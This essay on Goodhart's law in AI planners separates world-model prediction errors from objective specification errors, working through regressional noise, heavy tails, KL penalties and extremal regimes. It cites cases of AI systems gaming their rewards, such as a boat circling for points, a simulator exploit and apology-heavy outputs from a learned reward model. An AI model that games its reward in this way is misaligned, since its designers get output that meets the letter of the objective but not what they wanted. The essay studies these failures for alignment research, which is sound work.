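Monday's locked gate has no obvious place in the scheme. The stated objective was right and the code computed it correctly. The failure might belong in the last gap, with the robustness problems, but Krakovna and Kumar match no variant to the gap itself. Or it might belong in the third, if the robot's map counts as part of the executable code. Krakovna and Kumar set out to classify specification problems, so the awkward fit of a planner's bad forecasts is not a fault in their work. But it does mean that we cannot use their scheme to determine which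 variants are prediction errors.

### Every failure as a mistaken belief

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz presents the 2025 scheme from Convergence Analysis. In this scheme, an agent controls an intervention, cares about a target, and observes the target through a measure. Mateusz claims that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding the causal relationships between these three variables. An agent that knew all the relevant facts about them could in principle work out the best intervention, so an agent can fail only through ignorance or a lack of computing power.

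The typology sorts failures by which aspect of the causal diagram the agent got wrong. An error of structure concerns what causes what. Researchers developed drugs against amyloid plaques because they suspected the plaques help cause Alzheimer's disease, but if the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may not help the patient. An error of function concerns how a cause affects its result. Doctors used to advise parents to keep small children away from allergens, but this made allergies more likely, because without exposure the immune system cannot learn which foods are safe. An error of randomness concerns how likely chance events are, as when planners underestimate how often very severe accidents occur.

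Mateusz combines each of these three aspects with three reasons for getting it wrong, which gives nine kinds of failure. The agent may have learned something false, or something true that later went out of date, or its own action may have changed the facts it had learned. In a planner, all nine would be faults of the world model.

Some of Garrabrant's variants fit this grid better than others. Mateusz counts the causal variant as an error of structure, the extremal variant as a special case of an error of function, and the adversarial variant as a case where the environment changed between learning and acting. For the regressional variant, Mateusz supposes that the intervention raises the measure by a direct path that bypasses the target. This fits badly, because a basketball scout who picks the tallest available player does not change anyone's height or skill.

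A more serious limitation is that the typology starts from a given utility function over the target, so its agent already wants the right thing. Specification error is a difference between two utility functions, U and V, and it cannot arise here because there is only one.

### The planner's beliefs and the designer's beliefs

As a claim about planners, "everything is prediction error" is false. The robot's forecast on Tuesday was correct, so it had no false belief. The pair of reward functions in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, one rewarding action A and the other action B, is a formal example of the same point, because no change to the transition model can produce that disagreement.

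Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies a model of proxy failure that leaves out uncertainty. In one example, each state has an amount $x$ of happiness and an amount $y$ of beauty. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require $2^x+2^y\le 20$. True utility is $x+y$, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$ alone.

An optimiser that starts at $x=y=3$ has a true utility of 6. As long as any beauty remains, giving some up frees resources for more happiness, so the optimiser continues until $y$ is zero and $x$ is about 4.25. True utility has then fallen to 4.25, although every step had exactly the result the optimiser intended. The proxy and true utility are equal at the final state, so subtracting one from the other gives a specification error of zero there. The proxy's error is that it ranks the final state above the starting one, whereas true utility ranks it below.

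The claim is more plausible when applied to the designer. In Mateusz's terms, the university's intervention was the scoring rule it gave the robot, the target was an acceptable lunch service, and the robot was part of the causal diagram between them. The university wrongly predicted that a robot scored only on deliveries and minutes would behave acceptably.

Many failures that people attribute to Goodhart's law are simple prediction errors, in which somebody was wrong about what the system would do. The programmers who rewarded a boat for hitting targets along a racecourse did not foresee that it would circle the same few targets forever. They probably expected it to finish the race quickly. Someone who reads a hand-written objective and finds nothing wrong with it is more likely to have misjudged its consequences than to have written a correct objective.

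So Tuesday's failure is a specification error for the planner and a prediction error for the designer. The difference affects the repair, because a better forecast of the robot's behavior might have helped, while a better map inside the robot could not have. If someone from the university had watched a few simulated deliveries on a graduation day, they might have noticed the missing penalty.

The designer need not be mistaken either. Suppose Neth's optimiser starts at $x=y=2$, with a true utility of 4. Maximising the proxy now raises true utility slightly, to 4.25. The best possible state, with $x$ and $y$ both about 3.32, would be worth about 6.64, so the proxy gives up about 2.39. Neth compares this loss with the utility lost in finding and maximising the true utility function. If that is 3, the designer does better with the proxy than with the true function or by leaving things alone.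 A designer who knows all this will choose the proxy, so nobody has a false belief even though the proxy ranks some states wrongly.

Mateusz could answer that this is not a Goodhart failure, because the typology counts only cases where the agent later sees that it should have intervened differently. But that definition makes the claim close to a tautology, since it excludes any loss that better knowledge would not have prevented. Manheim and Garrabrant use a looser definition and do not keep to one position. They write that causal effects require neither uncertainty nor an incorrect understanding, because the regulator's own action produces them, as when a teacher changes the grades. Later in the same discussion, they attribute these effects to mistaken or missing causal understanding, or to a lack of foresight.

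A different kind of planner could hold the false belief itself. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions work that treats a reward function as an observation of what its designer meant to communicate. A planner built on this idea would try to maximise V and treat U as evidence about V. If it drove through the ceremony because it had concluded that the university did not mind, that belief would be wrong, and more evidence could correct it. The lunch robot has no such belief, because it treats U as the goal.

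The question of whose mistake it is comes up again when training produces a system that pursues its own objective. Krakovna and Kumar first placed this problem in the gap between design and implementation. They later moved it to the last gap, as a robustness problem, because it can occur even when the implemented objective is ideal. The trained system's objective is itself a lower-level specification. It may differ from the one used to train the system, and they say this difference can take the form of any of the four variants.

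### Scoring whole policies

*Reframing inner alignment* (2022) does the opposite and treats every error as a specification error. It was written by davidad, the online name of Dalrymple, who was later the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The post divides obtaining a safe policy into two tasks. The first is to find a function $J(\pi)$ that scores whole policies, such that any policy with a nearly optimal score is desirable. The second is to find a policy that scores that well.

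J must account for what a policy does in every situation, including those that never occur in training. It can't do this without representing how the environment responds, so davidad says that J must incorporate a formal world model. In the notation used for the lunch robot, $J(\pi)$ is $E_{\hat P}[U]$ for the policy $\pi$. A locked gate missing from the map and a penalty missing from the scoring rule are therefore both errors in J.

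The folding does not make the environment easier to describe. In the comments on the post, davidad called "realistically defining the environment" the "sneaky hard part" of specifying rewards, beyond the obvious difficulty of defining good and bad. Erik Jenner objected that a world model might be good enough for most purposes and still differ from reality in ways an AI could detect, so a policy could score well by J and be disastrous in use. He thought it hopelessly intractable to define the environment robustly enough to prevent this.

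In reply, davidad drew the old distinction again inside J, calling it "natural" to match a predictive model to reality, compared with matching an objective to human values. davidad also guessed that a distance of 1 per cent between model and reality could cause only about a 1 per cent chance of failure from this mismatch. That is right if the distance compares the probabilities of whole histories under the policy the system adopts, because no event can then differ in probability by more than one percentage point. It is far too optimistic if the 1 per cent is an error at each step, because the chance of at least one error over 100 steps could reach about 63 per cent. Jenner's worry also applies to the first reading, since the distance may be large for a policy that exploits the model's flaws.

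Dalrymple et al. (2024) keep the world model separate from the specification, so an engineer can correct the map of the campus without changing the definition of harm. This is harder if J is a single learned function.

In a footnote, davidad objects more generally that there is no unique way to divide a system into beliefs and desires. A system that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere because it forgot that people need it does the same thing as one that never cared. If the system is a trained policy that maps observations directly to actions, its behaviour alone may not show whether it forgot or never cared. The objection is weaker for a planner with separate parts, because an engineer can run the specification on real outcomes and see whether the ranking changes, as Min and colleagues did.

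### The simulator bug

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) collects cases in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective without achieving what its designer intended. Some are clearly specification errors. In one, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on a blue one. It earned reward for getting the bottom face of the red block high off the ground, so it turned the block upside down. A more accurate model of the physics would not have prevented this, because the block's bottom face really did end up high off the ground.

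A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk is harder to classify. It exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. A system like this does not have to contain its own world model. The training process tries out policies and the simulator computes their outcomes, so the simulator serves as a world model during training.

Suppose U awards 1 point per metre, and the slide covers 10 metres in the simulator but would cover none on a real floor. The kind of error then depends on what the designer wanted the robot for:

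| What the designer wants | Simulated slide, scored by U | Simulated slide, scored by V | Actual slide, scored by U | Actual slide, scored by V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To cover ground on a real floor, by any gait | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| To walk on a real floor | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To walk in the simulator, for an animation | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If any gait will do, the whole error of 10 points is a prediction error, because the designer would have been happy with the slide if it had worked. For the animation, the whole error is a specification error, because the motion is only used inside the simulator and there is no outside result to predict wrongly.

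In the middle case, the two errors interact. The model-first split assigns all 10 points to prediction, and the specification-first split assigns all 10 to the specification. Repairing either error would be enough. With correct physics the slide would go nowhere, and with a reward for walking it would get no reward even in the faulty simulator. In Wednesday's delivery, by contrast, both faults needed repair.

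Krakovna and colleagues call the walking task misspecified "because of incorrect assumptions about simulator physics". They use "task specification" to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward, so a bad simulator is a specification fault by definition. The 2019 scheme also counts environment code as part of the implementation specification, which would put the bug in the third gap, alongside the causal variant. In Mateusz's typology, the same bug is a false belief about how leg movements produce distance.

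Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the designer's simplified picture of the world, which left out something the system could exploit. This can happen without a simulator. They imagine a system that manages real traffic, whose designers assumed that the routing software had no security holes. A capable planner might find a hole and correctly predict what it could do with it. Only the designers would then be mistaken, and a more accurate world model would only help the planner exploit the hole.

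## Regressional Goodhart: selecting for noise

Random noise is enough to cause regressional Goodhart, even without a bug or a bad assumption. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus a normally distributed error, and say the effect "cannot be avoided" with any inexact metric.

Suppose a planner compares many plans whose true worth V follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy M equals V + X, where X is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance $s$. If a plan has a proxy value of $m$, Bayes' rule gives the probability density of its worth:

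$$p(v\mid m)\;\propto\;e^{-v^2/2}\;e^{-(m-v)^2/(2s)}$$

The first factor reflects how common plans of worth $v$ are, and the second how likely the noise is to supply the remaining $m-v$. Completing the square in $v$ gives a normal distribution with variance $s/(1+s)$ and mean

$$E[V\mid M=m]=\frac{m}{1+s}.$$

With $s=1$, a plan with a proxy value of 3 has an expected worth of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is noise. At a proxy value of 6, the expected worth and the noise both double to 3. The planner is still right to pick the plan with the highest proxy value, but it would be wrong to expect the plan to be worth that much.

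### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the largest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks the top-rated alternative should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 alternatives, the figure rises to about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected an error in their simulations.

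The estimates are unbiased for any alternative the analyst names in advance. But the analyst chooses after seeing the estimates, and so tends to choose an alternative whose estimate is too high.

All three alternatives in this example are worth the same, so choosing by the proxy loses no value. Dividing every proxy value by $1+s$ leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't change the choice either. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong similarly argues that, when goals are uncertain and the proxy's error is equally likely to go either way, an agent that knows about the error will still maximise the proxy.

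The correction does change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A plan with a proxy value of 3 and a noise variance of 2 has an expected worth of 1, while a plan with a proxy value of 2 and a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected worth of 1.6. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* gives a more extreme case, in which the noise is always either +10 or −10. A plan with a proxy value of 10.5 is almost certainly worth 0.5, because the alternative is an implausible 20.5. A plan with a proxy value of −8 is almost certainly worth 2, so it is the better choice.

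### Noise in the forecast and noise in the score

Suppose the university uses a planner to choose a timetable for its lunch robot from a large set, and the true worth of the timetables follows the standard normal distribution above. In one version, the specification is correct, but the world model forecasts each timetable's results from a single trial day, and chance events that day add noise with variance 1. In another version, the world model forecasts every delivery exactly, but the specification takes each timetable's score from one member of staff, whose mood adds noise with variance 1.

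The best timetable has a predicted score of 3 in both versions, and its expected worth is 1.5 in both. The two versions differ only in the score that U gives to the real outcome:

| Source of the noise | Predicted score | Real outcome scored by U | Real outcome scored by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Scoring only | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Half the variance from each | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

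The shortfall of 1.5 is all prediction error in the first row and all specification error in the second. In the third row, it is split between the two in proportion to their variances. The formula contains only the total variance, so calling the failure regressional doesn't identify which kind of error caused it.

The remedies do depend on the source. In the first version, running four trial days per timetable would cut the variance of the forecast noise from 1 to 0.25. The best predicted score from the same set would then typically fall from 3 to about 2.4, but the chosen timetable would be worth about 1.9 instead of 1.5. In the second version, asking four members of staff to score each timetable independently would bring the same gain. Neither remedy would help in the other version.

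Forecast noise occurs in online experiments. A company tests many changes to its product on random groups of users, launches the ones with the largest measured effects and expects those effects to continue. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the estimated effects of launched changes are often inflated. In an earlier abstract, Mudd and colleagues (2025) say that this bias grows with the sampling noise and the launch threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. Testing each change on more users would reduce the bias, but it would not help if the company was measuring clicks when it wanted satisfied customers.

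Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, suggest combining several proxies for the same goal to reduce the variance. This helps only with errors that differ between the proxies. If no member of staff thinks to penalize driving through a graduation ceremony, the average of their scores will not penalize it either.

### Whether Bayesian correction is enough

A planner that knows $s$ can eliminate the disappointment, on average, by replacing each proxy value $m$ with $m/(1+s)$. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of this sort. Writers on AI safety have argued about whether such an adjustment also works when the planner is uncertain about the goal itself, meaning what its designers want.

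Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, proposes that designers give an AI their best attempt at a goal together with an account of how wrong that attempt might be. In Armstrong's example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point per turn. With only that rule, it runs over a baby on the way. If the designers subtract 100 points for running over babies, it crushes vases instead. Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as one example of the things people value. From other labelled examples, it estimates that one unknown object in six matters, and that running over one that matters loses 10 points. Its best route then takes nine turns and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

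The designers may also be overconfident. Suppose that in hindsight they value one object in three, but they first estimate one in twelve, raise it to one in nine and then one in six, and stop there. A robot that noticed the pattern could extend it to one in three without being told, and would then risk only one object.

Abram Demski, who wrote *Robust Delegation* with Garrabrant, once agreed that Bayesian reasoning beats the regressional variant, though not the other three. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). The Bayesian correction removes disappointment that is predictable from the planner's own prior, but the prior may be wrong. Suppose the planner believes that $s$ is 1 when it is really 3. At a proxy value of 4 it expects a worth of 2 and gets 1 on average, and at 8 it expects 4 and gets 2. Anyone who kept records would learn to halve the planner's estimates.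 The planner may never learn this if it gave no probability to a variance as large as 3.

Demski therefore prefers calibration, which requires that no such rule for correcting the estimates exists. Bayesian learning guarantees calibration only under realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Methods that aim for calibration directly do not need this assumption, but they take time to converge and offer little protection at extreme values the planner has rarely encountered.

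In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong agreed that the argument needs realizability but thought it achievable. Armstrong defines the desired utility function as the output of a specified process for constructing it from human preferences, so a large enough set of hypotheses includes the right function by definition. Demski doubted that a system could handle such a large set in practice, and thought that people may not have an exact utility function to include. Demski also admitted to not having fully absorbed Armstrong's point.

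Even a planner that includes the true goal among its hypotheses may sacrifice it. Suppose the planner gives the true goal a probability of 0.4 and a false one 0.6, and must divide a fixed resource between them. If both goals are linear in the resource, the planner maximises expected utility by giving everything to the false goal. Demski first estimated that the true goal needs a probability above one half to be sure of any consideration. Armstrong objected that this holds only if the true goal is roughly linear. If its value is instead the square root of its share, the planner gives it a ninth of the resource, which achieves a third of its maximum value. To get this result, the designers would have to know about the diminishing returns and include them in the planner's model of the goal.

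Wei Dai, commenting on Armstrong's post, asked how an AI could discover an error to which its designers had assigned zero probability. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was still undeveloped. The *AISC team report*, written by participants in a 2023 research programme, takes a middle position. Maximising expected utility is the best an agent can do if its beliefs are ideal. A real agent has only an estimate of those beliefs, so the expected utility it maximises is itself a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies again at a second level. The report still expresses the hope that the effect is smaller there.

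Demski's argument is stronger in theory, but how much the objection matters in practice depends on where the noise is. A planner with a noisy world model can learn that $s$ is 3 by comparing its forecasts with what happened. If the noise is in the scoring instead, U gives the real outcome the same inflated score that the planner predicted, so the planner records no shortfall. Someone then has to judge the outcome by V to find the error, as people do in Armstrong's grid when they complain about the vases. The AISC report warns that an agent may have no reliable way to update its beliefs about values once it is in use.

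### Heavy-tailed noise

So far the noise has followed a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the noise has a heavy tail, selecting for a high proxy value can stop helping altogether.

To see why, suppose a plan's worth is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the planner accepts only plans whose proxy value passes a threshold. The table shows how many times more likely a plan worth 1 is to pass than a plan worth 0. The normal noise has variance 1, the exponential noise has mean 1, and the power-law noise exceeds any $x$ above 1 with probability $x^{-2.5}$.

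| Threshold | Normal noise | Exponential noise | Power-law noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | over $10^{43}$ | 2.7 | 1.03 |

With normal noise, raising the threshold increasingly favours good plans. With exponential noise, the advantage of good plans is constant, so the average worth of the accepted plans stays at about 0.58 however high the threshold is. With power-law noise, the advantage fades as the threshold rises. To pass a threshold of 100, a plan worth 1 needs an error of at least 99, and a plan worth 0 needs an error of at least 100, which is almost as likely. The average worth of the accepted plans therefore falls back towards 0.5, the average for plans chosen at random.

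El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove general versions of these results. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless, as with exponential noise, and strong when it is harmful, as with power-law noise. For power-law noise, they give a rough limit on how selective to be. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49 per cent of candidates can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

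Heavy tails can also arise from normal errors if their standard deviation varies at random between actions, a case the AISC report considers. Most of the extreme proxy values then belong to the actions with the noisiest estimates, and expected worth declines at very high proxy values. A world model with plenty of data about some plans and little about others could produce this pattern.

These results assume that the noise is independent of the goal. Under that assumption, optimisation can undo its own gains but can't make the average outcome worse than no optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the noise depends on the goal, it can. In their worst case, the noise has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest, and the average value of the goal falls without limit as the proxy rises.

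Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two cases without independence. If goal and noise are jointly normal with covariance $c$, and the goal has variance 1, the expected goal at a proxy value of $m$ is

$$\frac{1+c}{1+s+2c}\,m,$$

which reduces to $m/(1+s)$ when $c$ is zero. With $s=0.5$ and a proxy value of 3, the expected goal is 2 under independence, about 1.8 if $c$ is 0.4 and about 2.6 if $c$ is −0.4. They call this case benign, because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy among the top candidates falls to zero. The result requires the goal to vary more than the noise. With $s=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the same formula gives an expected goal of −0.75 at a proxy value of 3, so selection can do harm even when everything follows a bell curve.

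In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is low, and the goal falls to its minimum. They call only this outcome "strong". By their definition, a return to the unoptimised average is weak, though the 2024 paper counts it as strong.

### KL penalties

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score outputs, and then train the language model to score highly. To prevent the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. They usually measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities.

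Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely. If the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any average reward, however high, some policy achieves it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true utility has a light tail, that policy has almost no more true utility than the original model.

The policy behaves like the original model nearly all the time and occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. Suppose the original model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A policy that raises the probability of rewards above 1,000 to 1 per cent increases the average reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of rewards above 100,000 to 0.01 per cent gives the same increase with a divergence of only 0.002. If the reward had a light tail, with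 probability $e^{-t}$ of exceeding $t$, both policies would have a divergence of about 10.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, Kwa and colleagues prove that true utility instead grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. They also tested two open reward models, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for outputs with unusually high rewards but found none that a policy could exploit with little divergence. Using the best output 1 per cent of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03.

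But earlier experiments had found that true performance declines when a language model optimises a small reward model too far, which should not happen with independent, light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on utility. In one of their examples, normally distributed noise affects only plans worth between −1 and 1. A plan with a proxy value of 10 is then almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error, and no amount of further selection will find the excellent plans. Thomas and Kwa explain in an earlier post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, that they assumed independence to study the regressional variant. When errors depend on utility, that variant is hard to distinguish from the extremal one.

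### Whether the theorems depend on the source of the noise

The results on selection concern a goal, an error and their sum, so they apply to both noisy forecasts and noisy scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate their results with a prediction error. They simulate a recommendation algorithm and a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the algorithm has shown. The measure and the goal use the same formula for satisfaction, but the measure underestimates how strongly past content shapes the user's preferences. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, while another candidate scored 56,539 on the goal. The error is systematic rather than random, because it comes from one wrong parameter, but its distribution over the candidates still appears heavy-tailed.

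The KL theorem for language models is more specific, because it places the error in the reward and assumes that each action has exactly one result, as when a language model adds a word to a text. The second assumption matters because the policy has to make high-reward outcomes more likely by its own choices, which it could not do if those outcomes depended on luck in the environment. The proof would still work for a planner with a perfect specification and a deterministic world model, if errors in that model gave a few action sequences enormous predicted scores.

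A bounded specification removes the heavy tail in either case. If U is limited to between 0 and 1, no forecast can inflate the predicted score by more than 1. But the bound makes the specification less accurate, as Kwa and colleagues illustrate with a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are themselves heavy-tailed, so an agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

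## Extremal Goodhart: why it falls on both sides

A proxy whose error grows as its value rises can lead a planner to choose a plan worse than a random one. Independent noise can waste the planner's effort, but on average it cannot do this. In extremal Goodhart, the planner moves into cases unlike those in which people saw the proxy track the goal, and the old relationship breaks down. The definition covers both a world model that used this relationship to forecast an outcome and a designer who relied on it when writing the specification.

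### Model insufficiency and change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the relationship between proxy and goal can break. In model insufficiency, one relationship holds everywhere, but the proxy is a simplified version of it. Its makers may have had too few observations to find the true form, or may have preferred a simpler measure. For example, an analyst may fit a low-degree polynomial, such as a straight line, because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range. Optimisation then favours values where those terms are large.

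Suppose the true effect of effort $x$ is $x-0.1x^2$, and every observation has $x$ between 0 and 1. The straight line $x$ overstates the effect by at most 0.1 in that range, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. The line is too high by 2.5 at $x=5$ and by 10 at $x=10$.

In a change of regime, the proxy can be right throughout the observed range, but a different relationship holds beyond some threshold. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so the relationship between recorded wind and damage changes at the top of the scale. In another, the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the ground affects airflow.

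More precise data from the ordinary range could reveal a curve that the model left out, because the same formula applies inside and outside that range. But no amount of data from below a threshold shows what happens above it. In practice the two cases are sometimes hard to tell apart, since a steep enough curve looks like a threshold.

### Extremal errors in the specification

The wind instrument can cause a prediction error or a specification error, depending on how the planner uses its readings. Suppose the instrument never shows more than 40 metres per second, and a planner choosing a site for a wind turbine favours windy sites but subtracts points for storm damage. If the world model forecasts damage from the highest recorded wind, then at a site with gusts of 55 it forecasts the damage from a wind of 40, which is too low. Suppose instead that the specification subtracts points for the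 recorded gusts, because damage is hard to measure. The planner then correctly predicts a reading of 40, but the score understates the harm.

The best-known change of regime in a specification comes from the boat-racing computer game Coast Runners. The designers rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks beside the track. This was a shaping reward, a smaller reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. While a boat follows the course, hitting more blocks means getting further, so the reward tracks progress. But the best policy under this reward was to keep circling the same few blocks. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) presents the case as a misspecified reward function.

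Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind note that shaping rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward adds reward when the boat makes progress and subtracts it when the boat loses that progress, so a full circle yields roughly zero net reward. The failure did not require any error in predicting the boat's movements, and a planner with a better model of how boats turn would have circled more tightly.

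A broken vase is the usual example of model insufficiency in a specification. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each second it takes to cross a room, and the specification omits the vase on a side table. Every route of 12 seconds or more goes round the table, so U ranks those routes exactly as the owner would. The only 11-second route clips the table and breaks the vase. The missing term is zero on all the slower routes, so leaving it out makes no difference until the planner's search includes the 11-second route. The robot can break the vase even if its world model predicts the breakage perfectly.

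### Extremal errors in the world model

A learned world model forecasts best in situations like those in its training data, but a planner searches for the highest-scoring option, which may be unlike those situations. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, measured how one kind of forecast deteriorates. A process reward model takes a partial solution and predicts the probability that the solver will reach the right answer. A language model can use these predictions to choose between next steps, much as a planner chooses between routes.

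Let $r$ be the predicted probability of success, $q_1$ the real probability for the solver that produced the training data, and $q_2$ the real probability for the solver now in use. The forecast error is then

$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

If the original solver would succeed from a step with probability 0.8, the new solver would succeed with probability 0.5, and the network predicts 0.85, then the prediction error for the new solver is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. The 0.05 is the network's error for the original solver, and it comes from limited data or imperfect training, as in model insufficiency. The 0.30 is the difference between the two solvers. It resembles a change of regime, because the network learned a relationship that held for one solver and now applies it to another.

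Qiao and colleagues found that, with the original solver, forecast errors centred on zero for new problems from a familiar collection and were much larger for a geometry collection kept out of training. When a weaker solver continued the solutions, the forecasts were too high on average, especially for unfamiliar problems. These are prediction errors, since the objective throughout is a correct answer and nobody disputes what counts as one. The study shows that forecasts get worse away from the training data, but it did not isolate steps that a search had picked for their high scores, so it does not show how far a planner would exploit these errors.

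No world model can avoid the problem completely. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent inside its environment must be smaller than that environment, so it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of the whole. A wide enough search may find a plan for which what the model omits matters.

### When the attribution reverses

The world model and the specification can both contain the same sort of simplification. Suppose the university's planner now decides how many lunch robots to send out. Let $x$ be the number of robots in tens, and $y$ the number of lunches delivered in hundreds. The world model predicts $y=x$, or ten lunches per robot. But the robots get in each other's way, so actually $y=x-0.1x^2$. The specification gives a score of $y$, or 1 point per hundred lunches. But each additional lunch is worth less than the last, and someone has to clear away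 the leftovers, so the true worth is $y-0.1y^2$.

With ten robots, the planner expects a score of 1. Only 90 lunches arrive, which U scores at 0.9 and V at 0.819. With 50 robots, the planner expects 5. U scores the 250 lunches that arrive at 2.5, and V scores them at 1.875. The table splits each shortfall in both orders:

| Robots | Shortfall | Model first: prediction, specification | Specification first: prediction, specification | Interaction |
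|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.181 | 0.1, 0.081 | 0.081, 0.1 | 0.019 |
| 50 | 3.125 | 2.5, 0.625 | 0.625, 2.5 | 1.875 |
| 100 | 10 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 10 |

With ten robots, the two orders give nearly the same result. With 50, which error is larger depends on the order. With 100, the robots block the campus so completely that no lunches arrive, and each order assigns the entire shortfall to a different component.

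The interaction is the amount by which U overrates the predicted outcome minus the amount by which it overrates the real one:

$$0.1x^2-0.1(x-0.1x^2)^2=0.02x^3-0.001x^4.$$

When $x$ is small, the two errors grow with the square of $x$ and the interaction grows with its cube. The interaction is therefore a small part of the shortfall for small fleets, about 10 per cent at ten robots, but it reaches 60 per cent at 50 robots. Strong optimisation can make it unclear how much of the shortfall to attribute to each error, even though each component has a fixed and simple fault.

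The label for a pair of plans depends on the test, as it did for Wednesday's delivery. The planner ranks 100 robots above 50, while V ranks the real outcomes the other way. The failure counts as exploitation if we score the real outcomes by U, but as hacking if we score the predicted outcomes by V.

An engineer may not need to settle the question. If somebody corrects either the world model or the specification alone, the planner's estimate becomes $x-0.1x^2$, which is highest at 50 robots. That also happens to be the best fleet size by the true goal, so either correction is enough.

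This depends on the two curves matching. Suppose surplus lunches are more of a burden, so that the true worth is $y-0.3y^2$. Correcting the world model alone still leads to 50 robots, which are now worth only 0.625. Correcting the specification alone leads to about 17 robots, worth 0.81, close to the best possible value of 0.83. Comparing the two corrections is more useful here than arguing about whether the error was in the world model or the specification.

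The attribution is unambiguous when the interaction is zero, which happens if either component is correct. In the boat race, for example, the whole error is in the reward, while in the forecasts of correct answers, the objective is sound. The interaction is also zero if the specification overrates the predicted and real outcomes by the same amount. It is usually too small to matter when the planner stays close to the range in which both approximations work.

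### Learned reward models

In training from human feedback, a single network both predicts and specifies. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model $r$ so that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88 per cent. Once the developer trains the language model against these scores, a network fitted to predict human judgements becomes the objective.

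If $\hat R$ is the reward model's score for an answer, $J$ the score that would represent the judges' own preferences, and $V$ the answer's true worth, all on one scale, then

$$\hat R-V=(\hat R-J)+(J-V).$$

The difference $\hat R-J$ is the error in predicting the judge, and $J-V$ is the error in what the judge rewards. Whether each counts as a prediction error or a specification error depends on what we take the outcome to be. If the outcome is the text of the answer, there is nothing to forecast, and both are specification errors. If the outcome is the judge's verdict, and the specification asks for a favourable one, then $\hat R-J$ is a prediction error. The second description is more useful to an engineer, who can test the prediction by showing the answer to the judge.

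*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case where this test would help. A reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the language model came to apologise persistently, until training collapsed. If the judges dislike the apologetic answers, the reward model has mispredicted their judgements. If the judges like those answers, the developer needs different judges or different instructions. The two errors can also interact, because better judgements would change the training data, and so change the reward model's mistakes.

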